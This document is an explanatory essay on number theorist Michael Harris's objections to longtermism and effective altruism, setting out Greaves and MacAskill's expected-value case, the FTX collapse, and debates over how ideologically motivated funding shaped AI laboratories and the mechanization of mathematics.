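# Michael Harris's critique of longtermism and effective altruism

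## Who Michael Harris is and what he is arguing against

Michael Harris (born 1954) is an American number theorist and a professor at Columbia University. Since 2021 he has written *Silicon Reckoner*, a newsletter about computers and mathematics, in which he has criticized effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good. Longtermism, which took hold within that movement, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Harris objects to the ideas, to their ties with the crypto exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022, and to the part he believes they play in steering technology money towards AI and mathematics.

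Harris made his reputation in mathematics. With Richard Taylor he proved the local Langlands conjecture for general linear groups, a central piece of a large program that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He shared a Clay Research Award in 2007 and was elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 2022. Much of his book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015) is about people who call mathematics "useful" without examining the point of view from which it is useful. In his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*, he extends that complaint to machines. His Columbia page calls the newsletter "opinionated" and describes its subject as the mechanization of mathematics, his term for the use of machines to check, find or write proofs and for the project of extending that use. He ranges widely around that subject, and his posts between March and July 2025 included a benchmark of his own,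 an appreciation of the book *Empire of AI*, an attack on a venture capitalist's plan for universities and a message from an imprisoned mathematician.

### The question he brings to AI

The newsletter's first post, from 2021, begins with the $50 billion that investors had put into AI the year before and a bookshop shelf of books about whether machines are, or ever could be, intelligent. Harris says he is not qualified to answer that question. He wants to know how mechanization affects the purposes of mathematics.

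Harris observes that nearly everything mathematicians had written about mechanization treats it as a way to make mathematics better at reaching its goals. He replies that a change this large changes the goals too. If machines take over as much as their promoters expect, the word "mathematics" will come to name a different activity, so he calls the question of whether mathematics has become "better" "literally nonsensical". People can still ask whether the change is good, but they can't answer by looking only at mathematics as its practitioners now understand it. Harris borrows a distinction from Paul Ernest between mathematics that is good by the standards of knowledge (clearly expressed, properly proved) and mathematics that is good because it contributes to human flourishing. The gains expected from mechanization are of the first kind, and Harris thinks both its supporters and its opponents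 have largely neglected the second.

"Nonsensical" is probably too strong. Medicine today is very different from medicine in 1800, but people readily call it better because curing the sick was a goal then and still is. Harris must also claim that mathematics has no comparable goal that would survive the change. Human understanding is an obvious candidate, but if that is the goal, his case is still helped, because mathematics without human mathematicians would have lost something.

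The link to longtermism starts from a sentence Harris quotes from Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*: "Humans are the point." In 2021, he suspected that some of AI's developers, promoters and publicists disagreed, since otherwise Broussard would have had no need to write it. This is thin evidence, because authors often state things nobody denies, but it shows what he was looking for. He writes that most arguments for AI, when pushed to their conclusion, seem to imply that humanity is near its use-by date, and his own thought experiments kept leading him to the question "Why people?"

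Harris also set himself ground rules, two of which bear on everything he later wrote about longtermism. The first was not to predict the fate of his profession, either that mathematicians will hold out against automated proof checkers or that mathematics will become a pastime rather than a profession. The second was to present the positions he disagrees with, especially those he disagrees with most vigorously, in their strongest form.

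Harris's refusal to make predictions has held up well, and his arguments do not depend on AI failing. In 2021 he could still call the AI future of mathematics "largely hypothetical". By the summer of 2026, when he sat on a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, his colleagues Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales were citing the counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a result legitimately authored by an AI. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris (2026) disputes the AI's authorship but not the mathematics. He regards authorship as a political question that pure reason can't settle, and he complains that mathematicians discuss AI as a force of nature when it is the product of decisions by a few very rich people. In *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay published the same year in *Boston Review*, he describes mathematical research as a rare surviving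 case of unalienated labor and asks how long it will last.

### Effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded effective altruism around 2010. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023), a hostile account by a philosopher, the movement originally focused on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. MacAskill's first popular book, *Doing Good Better*, brought it to a wide public. In *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale sums up the movement's program as "scientific philanthropy". In practice, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates how much various charities must spend to save one life, and a donor who accepts the estimates gives to the charities that can save a life for the least money.

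Nick Bostrom, another philosopher at Oxford, coined the phrase "existential risk" in 2002 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). His 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also any permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future, so a catastrophe can be existential even if it leaves survivors. Bostrom also did the calculation that made the idea famous. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected hundred million lives.

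MacAskill joined the two lines of thought. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he extended the search for the most good per dollar to people who do not exist yet. He and Hilary Greaves had already written the most careful academic defense of longtermism. Asterisk's review of the book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, reports a mixed reaction among effective altruists, some of whom had been skeptical of longtermism from the start. An argument against longtermism therefore does not weaken the case for buying bednets.

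Longtermism has a weaker and a stronger version, which critics often conflate. The weaker version is that the long-term future is *one* of the key moral priorities of our time, as stated in the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend the much stronger claim that what matters most about people's present actions is their effect on the far future. They make this precise with two conditions on the most important decisions people now face. Every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future can begin as soon as a hundred years from now.

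### What a hundred dollars buys

The argument runs on expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Greaves and MacAskill take their near-term benchmark from GiveWell. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. On the other side they hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. A cut in extinction risk is worth the size of the cut times the lives at stake, so the cut that exactly matches the bednets is

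0.025 ÷ 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶.

If $100 can lower the chance of extinction by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶, spending it on the far future does more good than spending it on the present. That threshold comes from dividing two of Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a step they leave to the reader. They estimate that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by about 10⁻¹², which is some 40 trillion times the threshold.

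They know many readers will find 10²⁴ extravagant, so they repeat the calculation with two smaller future populations. The table gives their estimates in lives per $100, with the break-even point added for each.

| | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cut that matches bednets | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
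| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last column assumes a future of 10¹⁴ lives, which is the total if humanity stays on Earth, at ten billion lives a century, for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Under that assumption, bednets save far more lives per dollar than further asteroid work and slightly more than pandemic work. Only AI safety still does better than bednets, and its estimates are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on this. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They calculate that if the chance were 0.001 percent and $1 billion reduced it by only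 0.001 percent of its value, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets. They call that combination of beliefs unreasonable but grant that the point is contentious.

So the result rests either on an enormous future, made possible by space settlement and digital minds, or on guesses about AI. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates of 10³⁶ biological humans spread across the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ digital beings. Because expected value is an average, the largest scenario given any real credence dominates the others. Even a 0.01 percent chance of 10³⁶ biological humans contributes 10³² lives. The sum also depends on Harris's question about whether humans are the point, because Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. A reader who takes Broussard's sentence to be about people like us will not accept that all 10⁴⁵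 should be counted.

The argument depends as much on a less obvious assumption as on the big numbers. Greaves and MacAskill count a life in a million years the same as a life today, and they concede that even a modest discount for distance in time would defeat the argument. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future at a constant level is worth only about a hundred years of the present. They cite near-unanimity among moral philosophers for a zero rate. Economists are less united, and 38 percent agreed in the survey of specialists they cite.

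These claims concern which outcome is better, and people may have duties that do not follow from that. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition applies. The exception for prohibitions matters because critics often accuse longtermists of being willing to justify anything. Greaves and MacAskill deny, for example, that the long-run benefits of the French Revolution would excuse the guillotine.

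### Objections from other philosophers

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anyone can predictably affect the far future. He compares spending $1 million on global health with spending it on preventing extinction, and allows for later events, such as another catastrophe, that would wipe out the difference made. On his cautious starting figures, if humanity settles the stars, preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if the yearly chance of such an event stays below about 0.0135 percent. If humanity stays on Earth, the chance must stay below about 0.0000012 percent, which is very hard to believe. Allowing for uncertainty about these figures restores the case for preventing extinction, but that case may then depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal. Greaves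 and MacAskill list reliance on tiny probabilities among the weakest points in their own case for longtermism, along with the cost-effectiveness numbers and our ignorance of long-run effects.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's calculation overstates the value of a small cut in risk, because it treats surviving this century as if that secured ten million more centuries of human life. In fact, the risk recurs every century. If it is 20 percent each time, close to what several longtermists estimate for our own century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and the 10¹⁴ lives of the Earthbound future fall to 4 × 10¹⁰. With that number in the estimate for AI safety, $100 saves about 0.04 lives, hardly more than bednets do. (Someone who believes in a 20 percent risk would presumably also put the danger from AI well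 above 0.1 percent, which would raise the figure again.) Thorstad adds that falling birth rates may leave as few as twenty to thirty billion people still to be born, even without a catastrophe.

Longtermists can reply that risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly sets it aside in this paper. If it is true, getting through the present danger would secure an immense future, and the very large estimates of the value of doing so would apply again. Anyone who believes both that this century is very dangerous and that saving it is worth astronomically many lives has to give the hypothesis substantial weight.

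## What Harris says about MacAskill, Bostrom and FTX

Three of Harris's essays show how he thinks about rich donors, intelligent machines and the worth of human work, but he does not discuss longtermism or effective altruism in them, or mention MacAskill, Bostrom or Bankman-Fried. *Replies to my fan mail* appeared in early 2022, before MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* and before FTX failed. *Knowledge Collapse* and *Mathematics is not rational, really!* date from the summer of 2026. The essays therefore don't show what Harris thinks of the three men, but he has sent out at least 125 issues of his newsletter and may have given his opinion of them elsewhere.

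In these essays, Harris objects to the technology industry and to some of his own colleagues. Several of his objections also apply to longtermism, although Harris does not make that argument himself. Other critics have attacked MacAskill and Bostrom directly, often with arguments different from his.

### Money from crypto

In early 2022, Harris was already worried about the fortune of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur other than Bankman-Fried. Charles Hoskinson had given $20 million for a center for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. Harris had insinuated that Hoskinson was aiming at a hostile takeover of part of mathematics, and in *Replies to my fan mail* he refused to apologize, saying he had "no sympathy to spare for billionaires, tech or otherwise".

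His reason was that money makes people keep quiet. Harris had heard indirectly of a colleague who shared his reservations about a collaboration between mathematicians and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The colleague could not voice them publicly because he or she had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. Harris found it hard to believe that Hoskinson would welcome dissent in a center named after him.

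This is a second-hand story about a different company, and Harris gives no example of Hoskinson's center silencing anyone. He also grants that universities have always relied on donations and that any job limits what a person can say. Still, his worry applies even if the donor is honest, because people who depend on a donor have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

According to Crary (2023), MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an MIT undergraduate, in 2012 and advised him to try earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, describes this as a philosopher suggesting that a brilliant mathematics student become a banker. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX. MacAskill became an adviser to its longtermist grant-making fund, the FTX Future Fund, which committed large sums to effective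 altruism's own institutions. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022. A year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and money laundering, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

MacAskill responded on Twitter within days. Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* quotes him as saying that he was outraged if there had been deception and misuse of funds, and that he didn't know whether his rage at Bankman-Fried was stronger than his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception". In 2024 he discussed the affair with the podcaster Sam Harris (a different person from Michael Harris). According to *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, a listener's notes on the conversation, MacAskill asked rhetorically whether Bankman-Fried had been lying to him the whole time. The listener answers yes, because the prosecution had produced damning computer code from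 two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues.

If MacAskill was deceived, he is not guilty of the fraud, but he might have asked harder questions if Sam Bankman-Fried had not been funding so much of the movement. In a podcast interview earlier in 2022, MacAskill had called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam".

### Does the fraud count against the philosophy?

In Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023), law professor Michael Dorf argues that Bankman-Fried was a sincere effective altruist who broke the law because he was so eager to earn money to give away. Dorf traces effective altruism to a version of act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He says the lying and stealing were "not a bug" on that theory, because it holds that the ends justify the means.

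Longtermists can reply that the exception Greaves and MacAskill make for serious moral prohibitions would surely cover stealing from customers. They could add that the fraud turned out terribly even by utilitarian standards. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who maximizes expected value judges an act by the results expected beforehand. A fraud with a small chance of discovery and billions for charity if it succeeds could pass that test.

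Suppose a donor can stake a fortune on a 51 percent chance of doubling it and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. The expected result is 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 times the stake, so the bet is worth taking, and worth taking again after every win. After ten rounds the expected fortune is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the original, but the chance of having any money left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. Most people would stop early because a second billion is worth much less to them than the first. A donor buying bednets has less reason to stop, since the second billion saves nearly as many lives as the first.

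The economist Tyler Cowen put this bet to Bankman-Fried on a podcast in March 2022, with the Earth as the stake. After some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing.

The philosophy and the conduct are therefore linked through attitudes to risk. Someone who considers only expected value will accept some gambles that almost always end in ruin. The same feature leads to the reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits that troubles Tarsney. FTX's customers had also never agreed to have their money gambled. The prohibition on theft rules that out, but it isn't part of the expected value calculation, so longtermists have to add it separately. This doesn't refute longtermism, since most moral views combine good aims with limits on how to pursue them, but it does mean that nobody should rely on the calculation alone.

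Carrigan (2025), in *Why didn’t Will MacAskill predict Sam Bankman-Fried’s malfeasance?*, enjoys a jibe from Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. Becker points out that MacAskill had far more information than most people and still failed to foresee what would happen with Bankman-Fried just a few months after publishing a book about the far future. The jibe is funny but a weak argument, because longtermists claim that some actions change the odds of a catastrophe, which does not require foreseeing particular events. A doctor can know that smoking causes cancer without knowing which patient will get it. Becker's point has more force against the estimates for AI safety, which rest largely on personal judgement, because the FTX affair is evidence about the judgement of one of the people behind them.

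Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox, blamed the culture of effective altruism, which he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than longtermism as such, earning to give or billionaires' money. *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* accepts some of his criticisms but says he takes them in the wrong direction. Harris's remarks about Hoskinson suggest that he would be less ready than Matthews to excuse the money. Harris seems to be right about this, because an immature movement without a very rich patron could not have gone wrong on this scale. The fraud therefore counts mainly against the movement's judgement and its dependence on one donor, and against the philosophy only where people use expected value without limits.

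### Calculating what to value

In these essays, Harris does not dispute longtermism's moral arithmetic or estimate the number of future lives or the risk of extinction. His closest argument is about where values come from. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* he discusses the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics that he helped write and that more than 3,300 people had endorsed. He says nobody could deduce the decision to endorse it from self-evident axioms. In his view, people signed because it matched their values, which express "deep personal attachments", and he calls such a decision political.

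In his Boston Review essay, *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris recalls Leibniz's dream of a perfect language in which people could settle any question by calculation, including moral ones. He brings this up to explain the origins of formal proof and does not connect it to effective altruism.

A longtermist can accept nearly all of this. Greaves and MacAskill do not derive their values from logic either. They assume that present and future lives matter equally, and a reader is free to reject that assumption. But a reader who accepts it can't avoid the longtermist conclusion by pointing out that values are political. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Anyone who cares equally about all of them has to care about even a small change in the risk of extinction.

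Harris's point therefore concerns the longtermists' premises, whereas Thorstad works within their framework and corrects the numbers. Thorstad's corrections do not address whether people should compare futures by adding up lives. If Harris has a case against the moral arithmetic, it would have to begin with that question, and he would have to say which premise he rejects.

### Machines as successors

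Harris is much more direct about the replacement of people by machines. In *Knowledge Collapse* he writes that the AI industry sees thinking machines as "debugged versions of human beings". In the industry's view, human mathematicians are stuck with a beta version of intelligence and rely on experiences, such as understanding, that have no commercial value.

The same complaint can be made against longtermism. By Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and by Greaves and MacAskill's way of counting lives, a future with no biological humans could be a great success. Émile Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, has made this a main charge against the movement, using the acronym TESCREAL to tie longtermism and effective altruism to older movements such as transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes the label but grants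 that the concept is most useful for pointing out the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley. The label is weak as an argument because showing that longtermists share ideas or friends with transhumanists does not show that any of those ideas is false. Harris does not use the label in these three essays.

Harris is also less hostile to machine minds than his tone suggests. In *Replies to my fan mail* he explains that in an August 2021 post he had objected to hiring machines as colleagues only "if they don't positively enjoy their work". In 2026 he argued that an author must intend to be one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, he says, the blocks would not be its author. He then asks why an autonomous AI would intend to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer.

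Enjoyment and intention are facts about a mind, and a machine might conceivably have both. If a machine really loved mathematics, Harris seems to have no objection to it on these grounds. He would have to rely on his other premise, that mathematics is a human practice, which he openly presupposes. He concedes that the existence of human beings is a contingent fact, and that without this premise no necessary conclusion about mathematics follows from it.

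Longtermists have become more interested in what a surviving civilization would be like. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that they now pay more attention to dangers from AI that fall short of extinction. She suggests several possible causes, including faster AI progress, worries about government in the United States and a sense that making AI safe is more promising than it was. She thinks social reasons may also have played a part, and is unsure how far the shift should change anyone's mind. MacAskill has argued for a similar shift in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives. This answers critics who think longtermists care only about survival, but it gives no special place to biological humans, so it would not satisfy someone who agrees with Broussard that humans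 are the point.

### Earning to give and work people enjoy

The sharpest conflict between Harris and effective altruism may be over careers. *Knowledge Collapse* opens with Stefaan Vaes, a mathematician who told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians chose their profession because they like it. Pierre Deligne, another Belgian, chose it when he learned that he could earn his living by playing. Harris takes these remarks seriously. He thinks that what mathematicians enjoy is understanding, that they must share it freely for it to count as mathematics, and that nobody can turn it into money. He says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

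In earning to give, work matters for the money it brings in and for what that money can do. When MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried to earn to give, he was advising a gifted student to treat his working life as a means to an end.

One of Harris's examples shows how strong the effective altruist's case can be. In January 2026 Handshake AI offered professors in his department $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train an AI model. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labor, since the results would belong entirely to the firm that commissioned them. But at the top rate the job would pay $4,000 a week, roughly what it costs to save a life with bednets on the estimate Greaves and MacAskill use. An effective altruist would ask whether avoiding ten hours of alienated labor matters more than saving a life by donating the pay.

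Harris could answer in two ways. He could say that the work itself does harm. He is convinced that the future of formalized mathematics lies with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he may think much the same of training AI models to read mathematics. Effective altruists would agree that such harm counts, so the dispute would be about facts. Or he could say that morality does not require people to give up the work that makes their lives worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this, because they claim a duty only where the sacrifice is comparatively minor. Giving up a career in mathematics is not a minor sacrifice, though giving up ten hours a week for a month might be.

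Neither answer shows that mathematical understanding is worth more than the lives the money could save, and Harris doesn't claim that it is. He once wrote that pure mathematicians value their work for an understanding whose worth the market does not determine. When another mathematician objected that he had no right to speak for everyone, Harris agreed and noted that he had already called his own sentence "abusive and rather underhanded".

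### How fairly he treats his opponents

Harris promised in 2021 to present the views he opposes in their strongest form, and he comes closest with colleagues he respects. He quotes Gowers's argument for AI authorship at length, calls the position "a perfectly valid answer" and adds in a footnote that Gowers praised the Leiden Declaration despite not signing it. He also printed the response of Tony Feng, a mathematician who has trained AI models and who doubted Harris's suggestion that their ability owes much to mathematicians' hidden help.

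Harris is less generous to people he finds irritating. In *Replies to my fan mail* he calls some users of an online forum for the proof language Lean "borderline sociopathic", although they had been rude about him first. In *Knowledge Collapse* he presents the case for AI mathematics as a syllogism: AI mastered Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, so AI will solve mathematics. He then translates it into symbols and shows that it is invalid. Few serious believers in AI mathematics would rely on that argument. A much stronger one starts from the research problems that AI systems had already solved, which Harris discusses only near the end of the essay, mainly to complain about publicity and secrecy.

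Harris does not set out the case for longtermism in any of the three essays, so we can't tell from them whether he would treat it fairly. To keep his promise, he would need to answer Greaves and MacAskill's version of the case, which would be much harder than criticizing Bankman-Fried's conduct.

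## The argument that longtermism steers investment in AI and mathematics

Some critics of longtermism blame it for the AI industry, which Harris blames for distorting mathematics. Together, these claims form a four-step causal argument, but Harris makes only part of it.

| Step in the argument | What Harris says about it |
|---|---|
| Some rich funders believe that machine intelligence will decide the far future | Nothing |
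| Because of that belief, they pay for AI laboratories and institutes | A few rich people make the decisions, but he gives money as the motive |
| The laboratories use mathematics as a test and a showcase | He argues this at length |
| The money changes what mathematicians do and value | He warned of it in 2022 and returned to it in 2026 |

Besides the three essays already discussed, these entries cover a 2025 post on the book *Empire of AI* and a 2026 column for Columbia News. Harris may say more in his other posts.

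In *Replies to my fan mail*, Harris worried about the power of those "investing the most in promoting AI and incidentally the mechanization of mathematics". He later complained, in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, that colleagues treat AI as a "massive exogenous force", which is also a concern about who decides. He doesn't say in either remark what those people believe about the future. Any evidence that longtermism is to blame has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the early finances of a few companies.

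### Early money from people worried about AI

In theory, longtermism recommends paying for AI safety, which is what Greaves and MacAskill priced, rather than for AI itself. In practice, support for AI safety can easily lead to investment in AI. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway and could end humanity has a reason to want cautious people to build it first.

The earliest example predates the word "longtermism". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. According to Arc, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in 2010. Thiel invested $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investor. Google later bought the company for at least $400 million. Sam Altman, the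 head of OpenAI, has joked that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Other funders have stated their beliefs publicly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Current Affairs opened its attack on longtermism with this remark. Tallinn and Elon Musk both gave money to Bostrom's institute, and Musk, who had by then helped to found OpenAI, called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy.

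Open Philanthropy is a foundation close to effective altruism, financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's director joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy provided nearly a quarter of the total.

Anthropic is a stronger case. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, with Moskovitz among the other investors. Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX, roughly 71 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds. Crary lists the FTX Future Fund's gifts: $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, and about $7 million for fellowships, prizes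 and the like at these and other organizations with which MacAskill was affiliated. FTX's investment in Anthropic was about fourteen times the total of these gifts.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The causal argument therefore has at least one complete example, in which an effective altruist's money helped fund an AI laboratory whose model was used to prove a result that has unsettled mathematicians.

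### How much the early money explains

It is only one example, and far more money came from people with no known interest in longtermism. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant. Anthropic's stock market offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, or roughly 115 times its first two rounds combined. Harris suggests in his Boston Review essay that Google spent more than a million dollars on AI every ten minutes in 2025. At that rate, Google would have spent as much as Open Philanthropy's grant in under five hours.

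Early investment can matter more than its size suggests, because a company may need it to survive long enough to raise larger sums. But Google and Amazon both agreed to invest in Anthropic within a year and a half of FTX's investment, and in 2024 the managers of the bankrupt exchange sold its stake for about $1.3 billion. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic might have grown more slowly, or some of its researchers might have gone to work for larger companies, but it seems unlikely that the industry as a whole would be much smaller today.

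The two kinds of influence also came into something like direct conflict in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to effective altruism. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. If effective altruists had been steering the company, they lost that control when they used it to remove him.

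### Why the laboratories want mathematics

AI researchers wanted computers to master mathematics decades before longtermism emerged in the 2010s. Harris himself recalls that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted in the 1950s that computers would match people at mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within ten years. Longtermism therefore can't have caused this ambition, though it may have attracted more money to it.

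The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) gives a technical reason for AI companies' present interest in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can have a model attempt a vast number of problems, keep the proofs that pass and use them to train the model further. In most subjects, people have to judge the answers, which is slow and expensive. The companies also assume that a model that gets better at proving theorems will get better at reasoning in general. Harris likewise wrote in his Columbia News column that the industry had come to regard theoretical mathematics as an essential step towards AGI.

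His other explanation is publicity, since he thinks famous theorems are trophies that attract investors. In *Empire of AI, an appreciation* (2025) he brings up FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had secretly paid for it and, according to Harris, had exclusive access to it. When this came out in January 2025, his post about it drew more readers than anything else he had published in three years, but he says mathematicians then forgot the affair. His annoyance is reasonable, because people can't be expected to trust a company's score on a test when the company paid for it and saw the questions in advance.

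A firm that cares only about next year's sales would have both of these reasons. Harris cites remarks by two men, neither of which is about the far future. Altman describes a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity. The mathematician Geordie Williamson, who has worked with AI, warns that curiosity is not the main motive of the industry's laboratories.

People who worry about extinction do watch mathematics closely, but they see a theorem proved by AI as a warning, while a marketing department sees it as an advertisement. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky at length. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and argued that methods that work wherever a computer can test the answer should also work for improving AI itself. He compared the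 proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

The funders of mathematics institutes fit the argument even less well. Hoskinson, who funded the center at Carnegie Mellon, made his fortune from the cryptocurrency platform Cardano. Harris quotes him on a new "paradigm" and a "Bourbaki-style moment", after the French group that rewrote much of twentieth-century mathematics in a uniform abstract style. The language is grand, and Harris calls it messianic, but it is about mathematics. Hoskinson also has a business reason to like formal proof, since a mistake in a cryptocurrency's code can lose its users' money in minutes.

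XTX Markets, a London algorithmic trading firm, backs the AI for Math Fund, which began in December 2024 with $9.2 million for software, data and research. The firm's founder, Alex Gerko, has a doctorate in mathematics and has given generously to mathematics education. Neither gift has a stated purpose related to existential risk. The US National Science Foundation also funds an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, and longtermism isn't needed to explain that funding. Both private gifts are small compared with the more than $250 million that investors have put into Harmonic, a startup that aims to build mathematical superintelligence.

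### Veneer or ideology

Molly White, a writer on technology and cryptocurrency, thinks the philosophy explains very little of this investment. In *Effective obfuscation* (2023) she argues that effective altruism and its supposed opposite, effective accelerationism, which wants AI as fast as possible, both put a thin philosophical veneer on what Silicon Valley already wanted to do. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* calls longtermism the "parlor philosophy of choice" of Silicon Valley's jet set. The article is hostile to the philosophy, but the phrase fits White's view because it suggests a topic of conversation for people who have already chosen their investments.

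The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres take the ideas much more seriously. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) traces the race to build AGI to the seven ideologies in their acronym, which include longtermism and effective altruism, and traces those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, the builders of AI are pursuing a utopia, and the profits are partly a means to it.

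Ozy Brennan's reply in Asterisk separates the parts of the bundle. By Brennan's definitions, singularitarianism is a prediction that people will create superhuman intelligence in the medium term, longtermism is a moral view, and rationalism and effective altruism are communities. A person can accept the prediction but reject the moral view, or accept both and want AI stopped, as Yudkowsky does. Dave Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* describes longtermists as "tech accelerationists", which is true of some rich admirers of the philosophy but not of the many effective altruists who want AI development to slow down.

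By contrast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen evidently despises the idea at the center of longtermism, though his firm invests heavily in AI. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralize society and turn it against technology. Andreessen and Horowitz were probably the target of Harris's April 2025 post on a Silicon Valley plan to "fix" universities. Its subtitle includes the phrase "entrepreneurial lens", which Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) had used to present a podcast episode on overhauling the university and the openings this would create for startups.

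White's account therefore explains most of the investment, but not Open Philanthropy's grant. A gift to a nonprofit earns no return, and the foundation wanted a say in how OpenAI handled the dangers. Gebru and Torres are more convincing about the years before 2023, when a small circle of people who expected superintelligence founded or financed several of the leading laboratories. Ideas about the far future helped determine who started those companies, but they don't explain why ordinary investors later put in a hundred times as much.

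### What the money does to mathematicians

Harris's argument is stronger here, partly because it doesn't depend on what the funders believe. The non-disclosure agreement that silenced his colleague would work just as well if the company had no philosophy. In *Replies to my fan mail* he also describes a similar experience with the National Security Agency. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Harris and Allyn Jackson tried to organize a debate in a mathematical journal about working for the agency. Almost nobody independent wrote in its defense. People explained to Harris that mathematicians who had worked for the agency could publish nothing about it without its approval.

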